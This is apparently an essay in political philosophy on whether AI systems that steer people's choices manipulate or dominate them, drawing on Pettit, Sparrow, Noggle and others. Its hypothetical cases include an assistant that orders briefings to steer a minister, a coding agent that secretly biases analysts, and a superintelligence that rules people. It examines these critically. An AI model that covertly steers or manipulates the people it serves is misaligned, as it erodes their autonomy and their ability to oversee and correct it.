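Alfred Mele uses a thought experiment about two killers to argue that it matters how people came to have their values. Chuck used to have doubts about his cruelty and freely worked to get rid of them. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until psychologists erased her values one night and gave her Chuck's. The next day, each of them kills someone, with similar values and without inner conflict. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, and if they are right, blame depends on more than a person's present state of mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation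 cases* lists the abilities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values among those that matter on views of this kind. Chuck used these abilities when he got rid of his doubts, but the psychologists bypassed Sally's.

The same disagreement applies to Bob, the user whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. After his conversion, Bob likes the videos and may be glad that he likes them. A theory of freedom based only on whether people now endorse their desires gives no reason to call Bob, or anybody in *Walden Two*, unfree. This is a strong objection to using such a theory for AI, because a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they endorse.

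Theories based on history have the opposite problem, because nobody chose their first values. Parents shape children before the children can assess anything, so the theory has to explain why an ordinary upbringing is acceptable. Christman's test is also hard to apply when the steering is slow. If the assistant has spent two years making the minister more tolerant of its influence, asking whether the minister would now object tells us little. We would need to know whether the minister would have objected at the start, and even that would not settle the question, since some changes of mind are improvements.

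A person who loses autonomy may still be responsible for what they do. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people's intuitions about manipulation reflect a loss of autonomy, and he thinks responsibility does not require autonomy. The minister could then be answerable to parliament for a decision that was not fully the minister's own.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers also disagree about which influences are manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one especially influential definition comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers deception and subliminal messages but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice.

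*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone focuses too much on something less important to the decision. The definition covers guilt trips, since they make people feel guiltier than they should. It has trouble with nagging, which may not create any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025, Noggle broadened the definition to any influence that works by causing a mistake, including giving in against one's better judgement.

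The table applies these definitions and two of the theories of autonomy to three kinds of steering from the experiments.

| Theory | Reward schedule that favours one option | Flattery that builds dependence | True facts selected to produce a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Manipulative only if people cannot easily notice it | Manipulative if the selection is hidden |
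| Noggle (1996) | Manipulative if it aims at a false belief | Manipulative if it aims at undeserved pride or trust | Manipulative if it aims to distract from what matters more |
| Present endorsement | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless people wish they relied on it less | Autonomous |
| Christman | Autonomous only if people would have accepted the method | The same | The same |

In the task with two squares, players could not see how the system placed the rewards, so the influence was hidden. Many probably came to believe, falsely, that the target square held more rewards. But some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, prefer not to call it manipulation when someone changes a person's situation instead of their state of mind. The reward schedule changed both, as Iago does in *Othello* when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious.

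The definitions disagree most about influence that uses only true facts. The analysts in the coin-toss experiment heard only honest arguments, but they could not easily have found out about the coin toss. If manipulation is hidden influence, they were manipulated. But if either option was a reasonable choice, Noggle's definitions give little reason to call the agent manipulative, because it had not led anyone into a mistake. An assistant would be manipulative on both views if it told the minister only about a data centre's construction jobs to distract from how few permanent jobs there would be.

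Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on whose standards are used. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred. In its 1996 version, the test is whether the influencer thinks the resulting attitude is faulty. A supplier who mentioned only construction jobs to the minister, sincerely believing that they were what mattered, would then not be manipulating the minister, even if the supplier was wrong. Other philosophers judge by whether the attitude really is faulty, which would make the supplier's sincerity irrelevant.

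One defence of the assistant is that it has to present the papers in some order, so it cannot avoid influencing the minister. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man going to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, the minister will see some papers in the evening whatever the assistant does, but this does not justify saving the data centre paper for the hour when the minister is most agreeable.

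Nobody seems to have planned GPT-4o's flattery, which raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. The encyclopedia lists several ways to treat an algorithm that learns such behaviour. One is that manipulation never requires intent, another is that it always does, so the algorithm does not manipulate, and a third is that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead proposes that manipulators do not care whether their influence gives people good reasons. Under a related proposal, designers are to blame if they did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. This seems the most useful approach for regulators, because it is easier to check whether a company tested for flattery than to establish what a model intended.

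Even clear manipulation may not make people unfree. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choice, so it does not take away their autonomy. She adds that it is common in valuable parts of life such as courtship. Her critics reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense. For example, a minister who wants to create permanent jobs but approves the wrong project because of a misleading briefing has still made a choice, but it does not achieve that aim.

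Massimo Renzo accepts that manipulated people can still reason, and thinks this is part of what makes manipulation wrong. The manipulator needs the victim to reason, and arranges things so that the reasoning serves the manipulator's ends. The minister's assistant cannot sign anything, so it also depends on the minister reading the briefing, weighing the figures and deciding to approve the data centre.

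## Whether steered people would be enslaved

A minister can reason carefully about a decision, be fully to blame for it, and still be in somebody else's power. Republican philosophers think that being in another person's power is itself a loss of freedom, even if the other person never uses that power. Sparrow (2023) applied this idea to superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and concluded that even a kind one would make people its slaves.

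### Sparrow's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Anyone who can interfere at will in a person's choices dominates that person.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere at will in everybody's choices, however kind it was.
4. Everybody would therefore be unfree, and in effect its slaves.

The second step comes from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. According to his *Republicanism* (1997), one agent dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in at least some of the other's choices. "Arbitrary" here means that the dominator can interfere as it pleases, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire someone for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like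 at election time, so the employee still speaks only with the employer's permission.

*Digital Domination* (2025) observes that, under Pettit's definition of freedom, people can be unfree without interference and free despite it. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, while a taxpayer can be free if citizens control the government that collects the tax. Pettit also counts deception and manipulation as interference, because they misrepresent a person's options. A system able to deceive people at any time would therefore have the power to interfere with them without force.

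Sparrow responds to Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets by pointing out that a pet can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow argues that power used in people's interests leaves them free only if they could resist it. A defender of friendly AI might say that it would interfere only for people's own good, but Sparrow answers that the same could be true of a benevolent dictator.

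A friendly AI might also consult people and then carry out their wishes. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks power must be "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify their actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the justification fails. As a last resort, that means being able to overthrow them, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

An AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it would still be able to harm people if it wanted to. He argues that people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them, and he doubts that anybody could impose such a limit. Fixing the AI's motives permanently would also make permanent any mistake its makers had made about people's interests.

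The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow assumes, following Bostrom and others, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, and he says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a machine will exist. If one does, the argument doesn't depend on evidence about prediction or persuasion, since any overwhelming power would be enough. But the argument is much weaker when applied to the minister's assistant, because the minister can still dismiss the assistant, check its figures or ask a colleague.

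Pettit also distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. To dominate a person is to have power over their basic liberties, choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to make. Approving a data centre is a power of office, not a basic liberty. An assistant that controlled only the minister's official decisions would therefore not make the minister a slave in Pettit's sense, though it might dominate citizens through the state. An assistant that controlled where people worked and whom they married would come much closer to enslaving them.

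### People who do not know they are steered

People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. That is plausible if they know that it rules them. People who did not know that an AI was steering them would not try to please it or worry about its reaction. In the coin-toss experiment, for example, none of the analysts suspected their coding agent.

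Sparrow says the test shows whether people feel dominated, and so whether they are, as long as people usually judge their relationships accurately. Hidden steering makes that assumption false. Pettit's own version avoids this problem because it depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, which they can have without knowing it. Someone who learns that another person secretly had the power to interfere in their life discovers that they were less free than they had thought.

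But the test then cannot detect hidden domination. If a survey found that nobody feared their assistant, the assistants might be harmless, or they might be steering everyone unnoticed.

### Who the master would be

A person can be dominated without knowing it, but Pettit thinks the dominator must know, because someone who is unaware that they have the means to interfere is not, strictly speaking, able to interfere.

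The dominator must also be an agent. Pettit's fairly undemanding definition of an agent is a system that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings. The steering system built by Dezfouli and colleagues seems to qualify, since it tracked each player and changed the rewards when the player strayed from the target. It is less clear that the system was aware of its power. Its training on a model of people might amount to awareness, or might be no closer to it than a thermostat's temperature reading.

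There is less doubt that people who use AI to steer others dominate them. If a company knows it can change what a million AI assistants steer their users toward, and nothing stops it, it dominates those users even if it never makes the change. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas uses Pettit's account to argue that some seemingly innocent AI systems already dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on AI.

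If people drift into dependence without anyone intending it, there may be no dominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a dispute about such cases. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, though institutions can make domination possible. Labour republicans, who criticised industrial capitalism, saw domination in the system itself, because workers could refuse any one employer but not all of them. A ministry that could change suppliers but could no longer work without an AI assistant would be in a similar position.

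The philosopher Niko Kolodny disagrees. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he finds it hard to make sense of domination without an identifiable person, group or thing that dominates. He seems right at least about what the word "domination" means, which suggests that people in the drift scenario would have no master.

### Power, or the chance that someone will use it

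Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer try to explain, without using the idea of domination, why powerful people threaten freedom. They think a person is unfree to do something only if someone or something prevents it. Power can still reduce freedom on this view, because powerful people will probably use it in some circumstances. For example, an employee may be able to criticise the boss or keep the job, but not both. Power that will almost certainly never be used hardly reduces anyone's freedom. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but minds his own business.

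Pettit accepts that people should worry more when interference is more likely, but he thinks the power to interfere is a separate reason for concern. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a flood will stop someone from moving house next year, and a 1 percent chance that an AI will. The risks are equal, but if the AI does nothing, the person moves only because the AI allows it. Cutting the AI's chance of interfering to 0.1 percent would lower the risk, but the person would still need the AI to allow the move.

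If there were truly no chance that an AI would turn against people, it would be hard to say what they had lost, and Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In practice, people could rarely be so sure. A minister who estimates the chance of deception from briefings that the assistant wrote is relying on evidence the assistant could have distorted. So even someone who thinks that only the risk matters has a reason to distrust a low estimate of it when the AI's power is uncontrolled.

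Carter and Kramer's account works well for threats, but it is a poor guide to steering in this scenario, which excludes force and threats by definition. According to Pettit, they count only the removal of an option as interference. A misleading briefing removes no option, since the minister could still have refused the data centre. On their view, a successful deception could therefore leave the minister as free as before.

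### Is everybody dominated anyway?

A large enough group of neighbours could overpower almost anyone. If that possibility counts as domination, everybody is always dominated, and living under a superintelligence would not be a new kind of unfreedom. Kolodny raises this objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that citizens can be free from domination by their government only if together they are strong enough to resist it, but citizens that strong can also dominate any individual.

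Pettit, building on Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), replies that an agent that can interfere now is different from one that might come to exist. He imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would back them up. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes students who would all like to drive a professor out of the classroom but do not expect anyone to join in. They do not dominate the professor, because they are not ready to act together.

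The line between these groups may be blurry, but AI is much more like the customers in the café. Strangers have to find each other and agree on a plan before they can overpower anyone, but a company could change the advice of a million copies of its assistant with one update. So even if Kolodny is right that Pettit's definition covers too many human crowds, a superintelligence that already had overwhelming power would be one of the clearest cases of domination.

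Kolodny regards domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two complaints, one about exposure to invasion and one about being another person's inferior in a social hierarchy, and he gives more weight to the second. Only natural persons can be superior or inferior to each other in his sense, so an AI could not be anybody's master, however powerful it was, but the people who owned it could be. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about becoming the slave of a machine and more reason to worry about the humans who set its target.

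Considering a person's standing in society is another way to avoid finding domination everywhere. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination is structural and should be distinguished from opportunistic power. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. He briefly has power over the slaveholder, but the law still treats him as property. By this standard, an assistant that fools the minister once has only opportunistic power. It would come closer to dominating officials if they had to justify every departure from its advice but never had to justify following it.

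### What else "slavery" means

Sparrow uses "slave" in its republican sense. Pettit explains that the Romans contrasted the *servus*, who depended on the will of a master, with the *liber*, or free person. This sense is broad enough to include the subjects of an absolute king. American colonists used it when they complained that British taxes made them slaves, though many of them owned slaves themselves, and Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave-drivers.

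The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery more narrowly, as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), thought that defining slavery by ownership missed what was distinctive about it. He defined it as the permanent, violent domination of people who are dishonoured and "natally alienated", meaning they have lost the claims on parents, children and ancestors that others have from birth.

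| Feature of slavery | Would steered people have it? |
|---|---|
| Dependence on another's will | Yes, if nobody could check the steering |
| Subjection to powers of ownership | Perhaps in part |
| Permanent, violent domination | It might be permanent, but not violent |
| Severed kinship | No |
| Dishonour | No, and some might hold high office |

Ownership is the hardest of these to judge. An owner can use something, profit from it and sell it. A company that sold its control over users' choices to advertisers or governments would be treating people in a similar way. In *Kunarac* (2002), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia included psychological control among the signs of enslavement. But in that case, soldiers had held women captive and raped them. Steered people could still leave home, own property and go to court, even if an AI influenced what they did.

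Steered people would be spared most of what made slavery so terrible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melvin Rogers argues that republican theories are better suited to political slavery, which need not deny anybody's humanity, than to chattel slavery, which rested on a belief in black inferiority. Calling steered people "enslaved" is defensible only in the political sense, but most readers will probably think of chattel slavery. "Dominated" makes the same point with less risk of misunderstanding.

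### Contentment and consent

Steered people would not be free just because they were happy. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a tyrant could free people by getting them to want less. A contented slave would then be freer than a discontented citizen. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many options a person has, whether or not the person wants to take them.

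Berlin's argument shows that contented people can be unfree, but not that steered people are. If the minister could still reject the data centre, the minister is free to do so in Berlin's sense. To explain what is wrong with the steering, we have to say that someone has misled the minister about what rejecting the data centre would lead to, or has gained the power to prevent the rejection.

The closest historical description of rule by steering may be in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democratic nations would come under a vast, mild power that looked after people's pleasures and managed their main concerns. It would seldom force anyone to act, but it would soften, bend and guide their wills. Tocqueville thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit this power because it was new, and he would presumably have had the same doubts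 about "slavery".

Tocqueville also thought elections would not solve the problem, because citizens would leave their dependence only long enough to choose their master. Similarly, a minister could freely choose among three suppliers of AI assistants each year and still be influenced by the chosen supplier for the rest of the year.

Robert Nozick's "Tale of the Slave", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks how much such choices matter. It begins with a slave of a brutal master. The master becomes kinder, then lets his slaves work in the city if they send back three sevenths of their wages. Later he hands his power over this slave to the other 10,000 slaves, who decide by vote. Finally, they let the slave vote too, though this vote matters only if the others are tied. Nozick asks which change stopped it from being the tale of a slave.

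If each of the 10,000 voted by tossing a coin, they would tie about 0.8 percent of the time, and only then would one more vote decide the result. One person's lack of influence therefore cannot be enough to make that person a slave, unless we accept, as Nozick wanted readers to consider, that every voter in a large democracy is partly a slave. The 10,000 still control the result together, but they would lose that control if an AI reliably steered most of their votes. Republicans can use this difference to explain why living under an AI would be worse than being outvoted.

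People might also agree to the steering. But they can agree to use an assistant without agreeing to let it steer them, and they can't knowingly consent to an influence they haven't been told about. Informed consent is harder to dismiss. John Stuart Mill thought that freedom could not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, while Nozick thought a free society would allow it. Even on Nozick's view, people could sign away only their own freedom. A minister who knowingly handed decisions to an AI would also give it power over citizens who had never agreed.

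### Guidance by something wiser

Some people like the idea of a wiser guardian. In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that people would want to be "the family pet". The most direct reply to Sparrow is *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), which accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad.

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist. Those who want God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible.

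In one of Luck's examples, a decadent future humanity plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that can never act against human interests would allow the attacks, but an AI that can would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, and that we should want "optimal" freedom, which means as much freedom as possible under a ruler who interferes only when that is right. Luck also gives the example of parents, who need some uncontrolled power over their children to bring them up well.

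The alien example shows that some things are worse than domination, but it doesn't show that domination is harmless. The comparison with parents is weaker, as Luck partly admits, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Tocqueville had already noted that parents prepare children for adulthood, whereas the mild power he feared would keep people in childhood permanently. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, and people living under it might have no way to find out whether it was.

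*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) looks for a better defence in theories of political authority. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose the minister makes the right decision 70 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time by following an AI. On Raz's view, the minister has a good reason to follow it, even without understanding its reasoning. But somebody has to be able to tell which decisions were right without asking the AI, and Rost argues that a very large gap in ability threatens this.

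Fiduciary theories, which compare rulers to trustees, are also fairly compatible with rule by AI. Beneficiaries do not have to choose their trustee, as long as the trustee acts in their interest and they can end the arrangement. David Estlund objects to inferring authority from knowledge, a mistake he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not give the doctor a right to lock up the patient's cigarettes.

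Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds serious failures on four. Better institutions might address two of these by limiting the authority's scope and making the system more resilient. The other two are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its power, and Rost thinks these need new political theory. Ordinary checks on government would also tend to fail together, since they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

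None of these theories gives much support to secret steering. Raz's minister knows what the AI recommends and can compare its record with that of other advice. The minister could not do this without knowing which decisions the AI had steered, however good those decisions were.

### Must powerful AI make people powerless?

Bales argues that AI could gain a lot of power without taking any from people, because the power to achieve goals need not be power over anyone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, while the patients gain years to do what they want. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about the power to achieve goals, so it does not follow directly that people would lose power. That could still happen, for example if the systems took land or minerals that people needed.

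Bales grants that AI systems in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in Sparrow's sense, even without using their power, though systems that cared about people might set up institutions to restrain the other systems. Whether AI systems would actively rule people depends on more assumptions. A weak system could not do it, and a very strong one might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. If so, AI would have both the ability and a reason to rule people only within a middle range of capability, which it might pass through quickly or skip.

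Even within that range, Bales thinks AI systems might prefer trade to force, because force is risky and invites retaliation. This is less reassuring if AI systems can steer people, because steering also avoids open conflict, and people who do not notice it have no reason to retaliate. Bales accepts that AI systems might gain power over people without force, through economic pressure and social manipulation, though the argument that this would seriously disempower people is more complicated.

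Bales also distinguishes people's influence over civilisation from their ability to build good lives for themselves, and people could lose one without losing the other. An AI with a narrow goal, such as advising on a single share trade in the next minute, would have little reason to take away either. One with vast, long-term goals might try to direct a whole society's resources while leaving most people free to marry, make friends and choose their work.
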